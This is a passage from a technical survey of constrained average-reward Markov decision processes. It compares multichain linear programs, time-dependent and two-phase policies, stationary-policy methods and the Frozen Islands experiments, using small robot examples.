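The duality theorem applies to model B with the 25% limit, but the learning algorithm in the same paper assumes that an optimal stationary policy exists, which is false here. The state-augmentation method of Yu and colleagues makes the same assumption. The algorithm's guarantees therefore do not cover model B with this limit, even though the algorithm was designed for weakly communicating models and model B is one.

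### Limits that must hold in every run

The policies with a small crossing frequency meet the 25% limit in almost every run as well as on average, because they have a single recurrent class. The schedule of ever longer stays does too, since its shares converge in almost every run.

If only the expected average matters, the robot can also earn 1.5 with the gamble from model C, where it crosses for good at the first step with probability ¼ and otherwise never crosses. This policy is not stationary, because the robot treats the first step differently from later ones. *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2002) extends the idea to general models by switching once, at a random time, between two stationary policies.

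A sample-path constraint rules out this gamble, but Ross and Varadarajan proved that nearly optimal stationary policies still exist in a communicating model under such a constraint. They point out in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* that, in general, no such policies exist when the limit is on the expected average. In Model C, a simple case, the gamble earns 1.5 from Open, but no stationary policy that meets the expected limit earns more than 1.

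They construct the nearly optimal policies with a parametric linear program, in which one of the numbers in the program varies and the solver follows the optimum as it changes. The crossing frequency in model B shows how such a program can work. If the planner requires x(cross) ≥ d and lets d fall from ⅛ towards zero, the optimal solution is

x(stay) = ¾ − d, x(cross) = d, x(leave) = 2d, x(remain) = ¼ − 2d

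Each share changes linearly, so one calculation gives the whole family of policies. The planner then picks a positive d that makes the loss acceptable.

Ross and Varadarajan also used these techniques to give short proofs that unichain models have optimal stationary policies and that models with deterministic transitions have nearly optimal stationary policies. A sequel, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991), extends the result on nearly optimal policies to multichain models.

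In a communicating model, requiring the limit to hold in almost every run does not lower the best achievable reward. Under any policy, the shares approach the polytope in almost every run. If such a run also meets the limit, its long-run average reward cannot exceed the program's optimum. Mannor and Tsitsiklis's schedule reaches that optimum in almost every run. The best value in model B is therefore 1.5 under either kind of limit, unlike in model C.

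## Irreversible choices and policies that change over time

The near-optimal policies for model B all rely on the robot going back and forth. In model C it can cross only once, so the only stationary policy that meets the 25% limit starting from Open is never to cross, which earns 1 per step.

A policy that treats the first step differently can do better. Suppose the robot crosses with probability ¼ at the first step and, if it doesn't cross then, never does. This policy meets the limit on average and earns 1.5, but it leaves the robot in Restricted for good in a quarter of runs. No policy that meets the limit earns more, because a policy that spends a long-run share R of its time in Restricted earns at most 1 + 2R. The difference of 0.5 between the two policies is also the duality gap for stationary policies, which matters for methods based on Lagrange multipliers.

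### A program with a transient phase

The linear program for unichain models also gives 1.5 for model C, but only by coincidence. Its balance equations force x(cross) to be zero and allow any division of time between the two areas. The program therefore returns ¾ for Open and ¼ for Restricted wherever the robot starts, even though a robot that starts in Restricted can never reach Open.

In 1968 Denardo and Fox published a program for multichain models without limits that takes the start into account. It has a second set of variables, y(s, a), for the transient phase of a run. With Kallenberg's limits added, the program is:

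maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), subject to

- Σₐ x(s′, a) = Σ x(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′
- Σₐ x(s′, a) + Σₐ y(s′, a) = β(s′) + Σ y(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′
- Σ x(s, a) · cₖ(s, a) ≤ bₖ for k = 1, …, m
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 and y(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

The x variables are long-run shares, as before. One can read y(s, a) as the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s before it settles into its long-run behaviour. The right side of the second condition counts the expected arrivals at s′ during this first phase, including the start. The left side splits these arrivals into those where the agent settles in s′, which happens with total probability x(s′), and those where it makes another move. Summing this condition over all states cancels the y terms and shows that the shares sum to one, so the program needs no separate constraint for the total.

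For a robot that starts in Open, the conditions for model C reduce to

x(cross) = 0, x(stay) + y(cross) = 1, x(remain) = y(cross)

Here y(cross) is the probability that the robot ever crosses. The limit caps this probability at ¼, and the optimum is 1.5. If the robot starts in Restricted, the conditions give x(remain) = 1 instead, so the program is infeasible, as it should be.

The y variables are useful even without limits. If the robot could spend as long as it liked in Restricted, the optimum would be x(remain) = 1, and the x variables would not determine what the robot should do in Open. The solution y(cross) = 1 means that it should cross. According to Kallenberg, Derman's remark in 1970 that nobody had yet treated this program satisfactorily prompted Hordijk and Kallenberg to work on it. In 1979 they proved that the planner can read an optimal deterministic policy off any optimal vertex,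 provided every state has a positive starting probability. In each state the planner picks an action with a positive x or, if all the x values there are zero, an action with a positive y.

### Why solutions and stationary policies do not match

With limits, the natural extension of this rule is to use the probabilities x(s, a) / x(s) where x(s) is above zero and y(s, a) / y(s) elsewhere. In model C both areas have a positive share, so the rule ignores the y variables and gives the same policy as in model B. That policy never moves between the areas and earns 1 instead of the planned 1.5.

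This policy happens to meet the 25% limit. If the designer had instead required the agent to spend at least 10% of its time in Restricted, the program would still have a solution with positive shares in both areas, and the rule would produce the same policy, which would violate the requirement.

Solutions and policies don't correspond one to one. Every solution with a planned share in Restricted below 100% leads to the policy that never crosses, whether that share is 1%, 25% or 99%. A planned share of 100% fits many policies, because the conditions leave y(stay) free. Setting y(stay) to 0, 9 or 999 gives crossing probabilities of 1, 1/10 or 1/1000, all with the same long-run shares. Atia and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which whole families of solutions lead to one policy, and the shares that policy produces may differ from the planned ones. Kallenberg gives an example without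 limits in which a non-optimal solution leads to an optimal policy.

Some multichain problems have an optimal stationary policy that this rule fails to find, but model C has none. An optimal policy for model C has to depend on something besides the present state.

### Policies that depend on the time

Hordijk and Kallenberg let the policy change from step to step. Their method builds on Derman's result that the shares of any policy are a mixture of the shares of deterministic policies:

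1. Solve the multichain program for the best shares x.
2. List all the deterministic policies and compute the long-run shares of each.
3. Find weights for which the weighted average of these shares equals x.
4. Imagine an agent that draws one of the deterministic policies at the start, with these weights as probabilities, and keeps to it. For each step t and state s, work out how likely this agent is to take each action, given that it is in s at step t. Use those probabilities as the policy.

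In model C the weights are ¾ for "never cross" and ¼ for "cross at once". At the first step the imagined robot is in Open under either policy, so it crosses with probability ¼. If it is still in Open at the second step, it must have drawn "never cross", so from then on the crossing probability is zero.

Kallenberg works through a similar case with three states. Runs start in the first state with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 3/16 and in the third with probability 9/16. The second state gives a reward of 1 per step and has no exit, and the agent may spend at most half its time there, averaged over runs. The agent always moves from the first state to the second, but in the third it can stay or move to the second. If it always stays in the third state, the second state's share of the time is 7/16, and if it always moves, the share is 1. Weighting these two policies by 8/9 and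 1/9 gives a share of 1/2. An agent that starts in the third state therefore moves with probability 1/9 at the first step, and if it stays then, it stays permanently.

Such a policy needs little memory because, as Chatterjee and colleagues note, the agent only has to know its present state and count the steps. But it is hard to compute, because the second stage goes through every deterministic policy, which is impractical for all but small models. Kallenberg also considers policies with a different rule for each step inefficient in practice.

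### A random switch between two stationary policies

Krass and Vrieze (2002) avoided the list of policies. In *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, they combine two stationary policies, one for the first phase of the run and one for the rest, and let the agent switch at a random time. The planner can build a policy of this type directly from a solution of the multichain program. As long as the agent has not yet settled, it does the following in each state s:

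- With probability x(s) / (x(s) + y(s)), it settles. From then on it chooses action a in each state with probability x(s, a) / x(s).
- Otherwise it takes action a with probability y(s, a) / y(s) and decides again in the next state.

The program's second condition ensures that the agent settles in state s with probability exactly x(s), so the second phase begins in a state drawn from the planned shares. As in the unichain argument, these shares are then preserved at every later step. The expected shares are therefore correct even if the second policy has several recurrent classes, the case in which a purely stationary policy fails.

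In model C the simplest solution has x(Open) = ¾, y(cross) = ¼ and y(stay) = 0. The robot settles in Open with probability ¾ at the first step and otherwise crosses. A solution with y(stay) = 10 is equally good in the long run. The robot then settles with probability 6.8% at each step, crosses with probability 2.3% and otherwise stays undecided. It takes 11 steps on average to settle or cross, and the total probability of crossing is still 25%. A planner who wants an early decision can keep the x values and solve a second program that minimises the sum of the y values.

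The agent only has to remember whether it has settled, and Krass and Vrieze call the computational effort "minimal". They also show that a stationary policy is always enough once states and actions are added to the model. For model C, the designer could add a state "Open, settled", where the robot can only stay, and an action "settle" that leads to it from Open. The rule "settle with probability ¾, cross with probability ¼" is stationary in this larger model.

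Atia and colleagues object that the method needs an exact target share for every state, that the switch may not happen within a finite number of steps, and that the agent must carry a marker that is not part of the model. The first objection is minor, since the linear program provides the target shares. The second is also weak for the construction above. The expected number of state visits before the agent settles, including repeat visits, is at most one plus the sum of the y values, so the switch is certain to happen, although not by any fixed step. The third is more serious, because the limit no longer holds if the agent loses the marker.

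### Maximal end components

Research on verifying computer systems produced a very similar solution. Brázdil and colleagues ask whether an agent can keep several expected long-run averages above given levels at once. This also covers cost limits, because an upper limit on a cost is a lower limit on its negative.

Their method divides the model into end components. An end component is a set of states, together with some of the actions available in them, such that an agent using only those actions can never leave the set and can get from any state in it to any other. It is maximal if no larger end component contains it. Models A and B each consist of one maximal end component. Model C has two, one made up of Open with the action "stay" and the other of Restricted with the action "remain". The action "cross" belongs to neither.

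Under any policy, almost every run eventually stays inside one maximal end component. The planner must therefore decide how likely the agent should be to end up in each component and how it should divide its time there. Brázdil and colleagues put both decisions into one system of linear inequalities, again with one set of variables for the agent's movement before it settles and another for the long-run shares. Kallenberg's program requires the probability of settling in each state to match that state's planned share, whereas theirs requires a match only for each component as a whole, because the agent can still move within the component before it switches.

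The resulting policy follows one stationary rule to reach the components, then switches at random to another that stays in them. An algorithm can decide whether the required averages are achievable, and construct the policy, in time polynomial in the size of the model.

An example with the same structure as model C shows that some memory is unavoidable. In it, the agent aims to spend half its time, in expectation, in each of two states. The example also disproved an earlier paper's claim that stationary policies can always come close to the best result.

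The memory requirements change if the averages must hold in individual runs with at least a given probability. An exact solution may then need unlimited memory, as with the schedule of ever longer stays in model B. A randomised stationary policy can still come as close to an exact solution as desired.

| Method | Kind of limit | What the agent must remember | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hordijk and Kallenberg | Expected averages | The number of the present step | Goes through every deterministic policy |
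| Krass and Vrieze | Expected shares equal to a given target | Whether it has switched | "Minimal" once the target is known |
| Brázdil and colleagues | Expected averages | Whether it has switched | Polynomial time |
| Brázdil and colleagues | Averages in a given proportion of runs | Possibly the whole history; nothing for an approximate solution | Polynomial time for an approximate solution |

### Is the multichain problem intractable?

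Atia and colleagues say that a tractable solution for multichain models had "remained elusive" before their work, and that existing solutions needed an enormous number of calculations and lacked provable guarantees. They had already made the claim about tractability in *Steady-State Policy Synthesis in Multichain Markov Decision Processes* (2020).

This is wrong as a statement about constrained multichain problems in general. Brázdil and colleagues had given a polynomial-time method for expected averages in 2011, and Krass and Vrieze had given a method that needed little computation in 2002. Atia and colleagues discuss Krass and Vrieze in their survey of related work, but not Brázdil and colleagues. The remark about guarantees is also too broad. Kallenberg's time-dependent policy meets the limits, and only the stationary policy read off from the same program may violate them.

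The claim is much more reasonable if it refers only to stationary policies, which Atia and colleagues want to find. The two-mode policies are not stationary, so they do not make it easier to find the best stationary policy.

*MULTIGAIN 2.0* (Bals, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2023) describes a software tool for the general problem. It maximises a long-run average under limits on shares of time and a rule in temporal logic, such as "never enter b, and keep returning to a". In tests on square grids with two limits, using a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory, the tool took between 5 and 81 seconds on average for a 64 by 64 grid, depending on the rule, and between 107 and 883 seconds for a 128 by 128 grid. Fifteen minutes is slow for some purposes, but listing all the deterministic policies would take far longer.

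One of their examples shows why a designer should inspect the resulting policy. An agent on a three-by-three grid earns 1 for each step in one of two burning cells. It must fetch a watering can before entering either, and must spend at least 25% of its time at home. The tool finds a best average reward of 0.5 per step, using a policy that eventually settles into one of two separate loops, one through the burning cells and one through home. The agent has no action for staying put, so it can spend at most half of the home loop at home. These figures imply that in half of all runs the agent never fights a fire again, and in the other half it never goes home, although it could walk between the two at any time.

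The expected averages are correct, but the gamble is unnecessary. As in model B, the planner can replace it with a small flow between the two loops. Bals and colleagues provide options for avoiding solutions that include such a gamble. Model C has no such alternative because its two areas belong to different components.

### Bellman's principle of optimality

Without constraints, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it reaches. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and it lets an agent replan at any time without doing worse. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that in a multichain problem with a limit on expected shares, the only optimal policy can violate this principle.

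Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, set out his example in numbers. The agent may spend an expected 12.5% of its time in bad states. At the start, chance sends it one of two ways with equal probability. In half of the runs it enters a part of the model where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. In the other half it reaches a state where it must choose between two actions:

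- Action a leads to a part of the model that pays 10 per step.
- Action b leads to a part that pays 20 per step, with 10% of the time in bad states.

Action b would bring the expected share to ½ · 20% + ½ · 10% = 15%, which is above the limit, so the agent has to choose a. But an agent that started in the state where this choice is made would pick b, because 10% is within the limit. The best action in a state can therefore depend on earlier outcomes that were possible but didn't occur.

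Chong and colleagues argue that a form of the principle still holds if the limit changes during a run. The runs that go to the first part use up 10 of the 12.5 percentage points. The remaining 2.5 points cover the other half of the runs, so the limit at the choice is 5%, and a is optimal under it. They prove a general version for policies that satisfy certain optimality conditions with Lagrange multipliers.

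Model C works the same way. If the robot stays in Open at the first step, the quarter of runs that crossed have already used the whole allowance, so the remaining limit is 0% and the best policy is "never cross". If the robot crosses, the remaining limit is 100%.

They doubt that this would have satisfied Haviv, and their next example shows why. A person wants the expected share of time spent broke to be at most 30%, and has a small chance of winning a lottery. Someone who does not win and lives prudently is broke 20% of the time. If the chance of winning is 1%, a winner may be broke up to (30% − 0.99 · 20%) / 0.01, or 1,020%, of the time, which is no limit. The best policy is then for a winner to squander everything, because winning was unlikely.

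If a fleet of robots shares a limit, the robots that have not crossed should hold back because others have. But for a single person or robot, it is hard to justify a rule that depends on events that can no longer happen. Chong and colleagues connect this objection with time consistency, a requirement from the theory of decisions under risk that rules out such dependence.

A sample-path constraint avoids the problem, as Haviv pointed out. If the limit has to hold in almost every run, it must hold in almost every continuation from each state the agent may reach, so the limit never changes. In model C, the only policy that meets the limit from Open is never to cross, and this is true at the first step and at every later one. A lottery winner may no longer squander the money, because other people's prudence can't offset the winner's spending.

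But a sample-path constraint can leave no feasible policy. In Haviv's example, half of the runs spend 20% of their time in bad states whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues therefore propose placing limits only on the parts of the model that the agent's decisions affect. With separate limits on the outcomes of a and b, the agent may choose b both at the start and later. The overall expected share of time in bad states is then 15%, so this is acceptable only if the designer does not mind the time in bad states that the agent cannot prevent.

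### What happens when the agent plans again

Many controllers re-solve their planning problem at every step to use the latest information. In model C, this makes a limit on the expected average ineffective. A robot in Open solves the problem with the 25% limit and crosses with probability ¼. If it stays in Open, it faces what looks like the same problem with the full 25% allowance, so it crosses with probability ¼ at the next step too.

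The probability that the robot has crossed into Restricted after n steps is 1 − (¾)ⁿ, which is 44% after two steps, 76% after five and 94% after ten. It is certain to cross eventually, so its long-run share of time in Restricted is 100%. Yet every plan it made from Open was optimal and met the limit when it was made.

Planning less often only delays the crossing. If the robot replans once every 1,000 steps, it has still crossed in 94% of runs after ten rounds of planning. A robot that plans once but loses its memory whenever it restarts has the same problem, because each restart repeats the random choice.

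The designer can prevent this by passing on the remaining limit with each new plan. After the first step in Open, this limit is zero, so every later plan is to never cross. Alternatively, the designer can get the same effect by storing the marker that the robot has settled and replanning only within the second phase. Neither is necessary with a sample-path constraint, and the nearly optimal stationary policies in *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* don't rely on memory that replanning could erase.

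In model A, replanning is harmless because the unichain program does not depend on where the robot starts and gives a crossing probability of 1/6 every time. In model B, the robot can leave Restricted, but this only partly limits the harm from replanning. If it solves the multichain program at every step and uses the solution with the shortest first phase, it crosses with probability 1/4 whenever it is in Open and tries to leave with probability 6/7 whenever it is in Restricted. It then spends about 37% of its time in Restricted, about 1.5 times the limit.

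## Stationary policies for multichain models

A stationary policy does not need to store a marker or count steps. After a restart, the robot can look up its present state in a table and carry on, and an inspector can work out the robot's long-run behaviour from a single Markov chain. A designer may therefore want a stationary policy even if one with memory would earn more reward.

For a robot that starts in Open with a 25% limit on the expected average, requiring a stationary policy leaves the best reward unchanged in model A and almost unchanged in model B, but lowers it from 1.5 to 1 in model C.

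Stationary policies can also be harder to find. In model C, every stationary policy gives the robot a long-run Restricted share of either 0% or 100%. A linear program cannot describe a set with such a gap, because the average of any two of its solutions is also a solution. According to Atia and colleagues, finding the right stationary policy for a multichain model would generally require a combinatorial search. Practical methods therefore search only some of the stationary policies, chosen so that the actual shares match the planned ones.

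### Policies that keep visiting every state

Velasquez considers only policies under which all the states form one recurrent class. The balance equations then have a single solution, so the plan cannot differ from the agent's behaviour. The method takes the linear program for unichain models and adds conditions that force the states to stay connected. The conditions describe an imaginary flow:

- One state, chosen at random, is the source and sends flow to its neighbours.
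- The flow along a transition cannot exceed the long-run frequency of that transition.
- Every other state must receive some flow, and must receive more than it passes on.

Flow can travel only along transitions that the agent makes. Each state uses up some flow, so a loop cut off from the source cannot sustain a flow. Every state must therefore be reachable from the source. A second flow, which runs backwards along the transitions, ensures that the agent can also reach the source from every state.

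In model B, these conditions rule out the plan in which the robot never crosses. The program has to assign a small positive frequency d to crossing, and it returns one of the near-optimal policies that earn 1.5 − d.

Under the computed policy, Velasquez's robot on the four-by-four grid spent 71% of its time at the communication links, just above the required 70%, and 1.8% at the meeting point, between the limits of 1% and 10%. In tests on random models, the simplex method took less than a second for 1,000 states and about nine minutes for 10,000.

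A deterministic policy would be even easier to inspect, but Velasquez proves that finding one is NP-hard. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a round trip through a network can visit every point exactly once. Each of the n points becomes a state, each arrow becomes an action, and the agent must spend exactly 1/n of its time in each state in the long run. A deterministic policy always takes the same arrow out of a state, so it can keep visiting all n states only by following such a round trip. A randomised policy can use several arrows out of the same state, and a linear program can find one in polynomial time.

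The method has no solution if the agent cannot undo some move, as in model C.

### Confining the long run to terminal components

Atia and colleagues allow the agent to leave states for good. They first find the terminal components of the transition graph that the agent can reach from the start. They then take Kallenberg's program, with its long-run shares x and transient visits y, and add two requirements:

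- x(s, a) = 0 for every action in every state outside the terminal components
- the policy must have exactly one recurrent class in each terminal component.

The planner computes the policy from x and y with the same rule as before. In Kallenberg's program, this rule can fail in a state where both x and y are positive.

The new requirements prevent this outside the terminal components, where x is zero. The agent therefore follows the y variables there and enters each component with the planned probability. Inside a component, the single recurrent class fixes the proportions between the states. These proportions and the probability of entering the component determine every share.

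For example, suppose the robot in model C has a second exit from Open, to a Depot that earns 2 per step and has no way out. Restricted and the Depot are then the terminal components, and Open must have a long-run share of zero. The limit allows the robot to end up in Restricted with probability ¼, so it ends up in the Depot with probability ¾ and earns

¼ · 3 + ¾ · 2 = 2.25

Under one policy that achieves this, the robot leaves Open at the first step and goes to Restricted with probability ¼ or to the Depot with probability ¾. It needs no memory because it never returns to Open to choose again.

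### Three classes of policy

There are several ways to make sure that a terminal component has only one recurrent class. Atia and colleagues define three classes of policy, each larger than the one before.

| Class | What the agent must do in each terminal component | How the program ensures it |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-preserving | Use every action in every state | Every x(s, a) is above zero |
| Class-preserving | Keep visiting every state, though it may leave actions unused | Velasquez's two flows, within each component |
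| Class-preserving up to unichain | Settle into one recurrent class, though other states may be transient | Extra conditions, added one round at a time |

Their earlier paper, *Steady-State Policy Synthesis in Multichain Markov Decision Processes*, covered only edge-preserving policies.

A linear program cannot handle the condition x(s, a) > 0 exactly, since the best solution may lie at zero. In practice the planner requires x(s, a) ≥ ε for a small positive ε. In model B, the best edge-preserving policy then has a crossing frequency of ε and earns 1.5 − ε. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the robot stays in Open for an average of 7,500 steps per visit and in Restricted for 2,500.

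For the largest class, no fixed set of linear conditions is available, because the planner does not know in advance which states should be recurrent. Atia and colleagues use an iterative algorithm instead:

1. Solve the program without any condition on connections.
2. In each terminal component, draw a graph of the states and actions that have positive shares. If each graph is strongly connected, read off the policy and stop.
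3. Otherwise, find a set of states from which none of the actions in use leads to the rest of the component. Require the actions that do lead out of this set to have a positive total share, and solve the program again.

In model B, the first round assigns ¾ to staying in Open and ¼ to staying in Restricted. No action in use leads from Open to Restricted, so the algorithm adds the condition x(cross) ≥ ε. The balance equation then makes x(leave) at least 2ε, which connects the areas in both directions, and the algorithm stops after the second round.

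If the first round gives connected graphs, the policy is the best in its class. Otherwise it may not be, because the algorithm adds each condition without considering how it will affect later rounds. The number of rounds can also be very large in theory. A component with N states has up to 2ᴺ sets that might need a condition, or about 65,000 for 16 states and 10³⁰ for 100. In the reported experiments, a few rounds were enough, and one example with 15 states took three.

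Atia and colleagues argue that the algorithm must eventually find a policy, since in the worst case it adds conditions until the agent uses every action. But this argument holds only if some edge-preserving policy meets the limits. Suppose the robot in model B must have a long-run crossing frequency of zero as well as a Restricted share of at most 25%. The first round gives the same plan as before. The new condition x(cross) ≥ ε then contradicts the limit on crossings, so the program has no solution, even though "never cross" meets both limits and belongs to the largest class.

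### The Frozen Islands experiment

The main test uses Atia and colleagues' icy island world, a grid of 64 squares. The agent starts at a random place on a large island of 32 squares. From there it can move to either of two small islands of 16 squares each, which it can never leave. Each small island has four squares with logs, one with a canoe and one fishing site.

The agent earns 1 for each step at a fishing site. On each of the two small islands, it must spend at least 25% of the total time at the logs, 5% at the canoe and 10% at the fishing site. These shares are averaged over runs.

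Atia and colleagues computed a policy with each method and compared the planned shares with those that the policy actually produces:

| Method | Logs on island 1: planned, actual | Logs on island 2: planned, actual | Reward per step: planned, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kallenberg's program | 0.25, 0.17 | 0.25, 0.36 | 0.3621, 0.3278 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.999 | 0.25, 0.04 | 0.25, 0 | 0.3576, 0.9061 |
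| Discounted, γ = 0.9999 | 0.25, 0.18 | 0.25, 0.15 | 0.3617, 0.5530 |
| Edge-preserving | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.3547, 0.3547 |
| Class-preserving | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.3605, 0.3605 |
| Class-preserving up to unichain | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.3621, 0.3621 |

The stationary policy from Kallenberg's program also missed the canoe limit on island 1, with a share of 0.04. Its shares on island 1 were all about 70% to 80% of the planned values, while those on island 2 were about 40% too high. This suggests that too few runs ended on island 1, and that the agent behaved roughly as planned once it was on an island. The discounted policies earned more than planned because they kept the agent fishing when it should have been at the logs.

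All three new methods matched their plans. The last also earned the same reward, to four decimal places, as the plan computed with Kallenberg's program. No policy that meets the limits can earn more than that, even with memory, so requiring a stationary policy reduced the reward by practically nothing here.

The policies meet the six limits only on average, across runs that end on different islands. In each run, the agent can stay on only one of the small islands, so it breaks all the limits for the other. A designer who wanted the agent to spend enough time at the logs in every run would have to set a limit relative to the time it spends on each island.

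### Visits before the agent settles

The same programs can bound the expected number of visits to states that the agent eventually leaves for good, because y(s) equals that number for all three classes of policy. In a second experiment, the agent had to make an average of at least 10 visits to the squares with tools on the large island, 12 to those with fuel and 15 to those with supplies. The solution to Kallenberg's program gave 19.3, 15.5 and 21.2 visits, but the agent made only 5.6, 4.0 and 5.8 when it followed the resulting policy. With the new methods, the agent made about 19, 15 and 21 visits, which again matched the programs' solutions.

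Such limits are useful even when the designer does not care about the visits themselves. The long-run reward is the same however late the agent reaches a small island, so the program's objective does not favour an early arrival. In 5,000 simulated runs by Atia and colleagues, the agent spent too long on the large island on average. After they limited the expected number of steps there to 5, the average reward and the shares approached their long-run values much sooner.

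### Choosing between the three classes

Atia and colleagues present the larger policy classes as a way to earn more reward. In their Toll Collector example, the agent ends up in one of three cities and can travel directly between any two counties of that city. In each city, only the journeys back and forth between two particular counties earn a reward. A policy in the largest class can keep to these journeys, while a class-preserving policy must visit every county and an edge-preserving policy must use every road. In the experiments, the reward lost grew linearly with the number of counties for class-preserving policies and quadratically for edge-preserving policies.

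But these losses come mostly from the choice of ε. With 25 counties in each city, there are 1,800 possible journeys, and only six earn a reward. Atia and colleagues say they used ε = 10⁻⁴. If the agent must spend at least that share of its time on each journey, it has to spend about 18% of its time on journeys that earn nothing. With ε = 10⁻⁶, this would fall to about 0.2%.

In general, if some edge-preserving policy meets the limits, the three classes can come equally close to the same best reward. This follows from the averaging argument used for communicating models. The planner takes the best solution found without any condition on connections and mixes in a small amount of an edge-preserving solution.

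The classes differ more fundamentally when a limit rules out some states or actions. If the robot in model A is allowed no time in Restricted, no edge-preserving or class-preserving policy is feasible, because both kinds must keep visiting Restricted. The largest class contains the policy "never cross", which the algorithm finds in the first round.

Computing time is another consideration. On larger versions of Frozen Islands, the average times in seconds for a single linear program were:

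| Grid | Edge-preserving | Class-preserving | One round of the iterative algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 64 × 64 | 0.12 | 20 | 0.16 |
| 128 × 128 | 20 | 934 | 5.4 |

Class-preserving policies take the longest to compute because the flow conditions add many unknowns. The edge-preserving program is simple and fast, but its policy uses every action in every recurrent state, including actions whose only purpose is to keep the component connected. The iterative algorithm tends to give a policy with fewer such actions, which is an advantage if people have to inspect it.

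### What the restriction excludes

All three classes fail in model C. Restricted is the only terminal component, so the program requires x(Open) = 0 and therefore x(Restricted) = 1. This violates the 25% limit, so the program has no solution, even though a robot that never crosses meets the limit with a share of 0%.

Atia and colleagues acknowledge that their method "restricts the long-term play to the TSCCs" (terminal strongly connected components). But they also claim that it always produces a stationary policy that meets the limits if one exists. Model C is a counterexample, unless they mean only that the method succeeds when one of their three classes contains such a policy.

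Terminal components include only places the agent cannot leave. Open is not terminal, because the robot could cross, but the robot can also choose to stay there forever. Brázdil and colleagues use maximal end components, which include such places, so their method can plan for a robot that stays in Open.

This matters most when the limit is meant to stop the agent from taking an irreversible step. The safe policy may then be to stay where the agent still has a choice, which the restriction forbids. Frozen Islands does not test this, because the large island has no rewards and no long-run limits, so the agent has no reason to stay there.

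A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by deleting actions. In model C, deleting "cross" makes Open a terminal component, and the program then returns the policy of staying there. But the designer has to choose which actions to delete. If each of k one-way actions could be kept or deleted, there are 2ᵏ versions of the model to try, which is a combinatorial search again.

All three classes also require the agent to reach every terminal component with positive probability, even one where it earns nothing. If the robot in the Depot example had a limit of zero on Restricted, no policy in these classes would be feasible, although going straight to the Depot would meet the limit. Deleting Restricted from the model beforehand, as Velasquez does with forbidden states, solves this.

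Atia and colleagues go beyond the three classes by giving a condition on the rewards that guarantees a correct stationary policy. They acknowledge that the condition is conservative and hard to verify, and they leave arbitrary sets of stationary policies to future work. The condition still rules out long-run time outside the terminal components, so it does not help in model C.

### Adding rules about the order of events

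Limits on shares of time do not control the order in which things happen. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, for example "do not enter a dangerous area until you have the tool". In the 2019 paper, Velasquez explained why the two kinds of requirement are hard to combine. Linear programs for temporal rules usually treat the action probabilities π(a | s) as unknowns, while programs for long-run shares use x(s, a). To make them describe the same policy, the planner needs the equation

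x(s, a) = π(a | s) · x(s)

which multiplies two unknowns. The resulting program is no longer linear and is hard to solve.

Velasquez, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications*, avoid the product by allowing only deterministic choices. If every π(a | s) is either 0 or 1, the linear condition x(s, a) ≤ π(a | s) is enough. An action the agent does not choose gets a share of zero, so the chosen action gets the state's whole share. However, some of the unknowns must now be whole numbers, which makes the problem an integer linear program, a type of problem for which no known method is fast in every case.

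The planner tracks the temporal rule with an automaton, a small machine that records what has happened so far. If the rule is that the agent must fetch a tool before entering danger, the automaton has three states: "no tool yet", "tool fetched in time" and "danger entered too early". The planner pairs each state of the model with each state of the automaton and looks for a stationary policy on the pairs. The agent needs some memory to follow this policy in the original model, but an inspector can easily see what each piece of memory means.

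One example is a three-by-three grid where the agent moves as intended 80% of the time and otherwise slips sideways. It must obey the rule about the tool and spend at least 75% of its time at home. Under the computed policy, it spends 76% of its time there, but it breaks the rule in some runs because it can slip into danger before it has the tool. The program allows this because it only requires a positive share of time in states where the rule holds. If moves never fail and the start is fixed, a deterministic policy has only one possible run, so a positive probability of obeying the rule means the agent certainly obeys it.

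Velasquez and colleagues measured computing times on grids of this kind, using 100 random grids for each of eight combinations of rules and limits. The average time was at most 13 seconds on eight-by-eight grids. On 16-by-16 grids, it ranged from 1.4 seconds to more than five and a half minutes, depending on the combination.

Their program also requires the agent's movement among the original states to have a single recurrent class. Unlike the methods of Atia and colleagues, it does not require this class to lie in a terminal component. It can therefore find "never cross" in model C when the temporal rule is always true. In models A and B, it misses the better policies because those policies randomise.

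| Method, with a 25% limit and a start in Open | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velasquez | 1.375 | Just under 1.5 | No solution |
| Atia and colleagues | 1.375 | Just under 1.5 | No solution |
| Velasquez and colleagues, without a temporal rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best stationary policy | 1.375 | Just under 1.5 | 1 |
| Best policy with memory | 1.375 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

None of the three methods finds the best stationary policy in all three models. Velasquez and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the general problem of meeting arbitrary steady-state limits in multichain models "remains open". That was true only for stationary policies, because Brázdil and colleagues' method already covered policies with memory.

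MULTIGAIN 2.0, the tool by Bals and colleagues, shows that the combination with temporal logic is much easier if the policy may both randomise and use memory. Its largest test grids had 64 times as many squares as the largest in the 2021 tests, yet it took less than fifteen minutes on average.

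## Constraints and penalties: when Lagrange multipliers give the right answer

A designer can replace the limit with a penalty, subtracted from the reward for every step in the Restricted area. The problem then has no constraint, so any standard MDP method can solve it. But the penalty has to be the right size, and in many problems no size leads reliably to the best policy within the limit.

### Turning the limit into a price

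For a limit C(π) ≤ b and a price λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian of a policy π is

L(π, λ) = g(π) + λ · (b − C(π))

A policy loses λ, the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost above the limit b and gains λ for each unit below it. The term λ · b is the same for every policy, so maximising the Lagrangian means solving an ordinary MDP with reward r(s, a) − λ · c(s, a).

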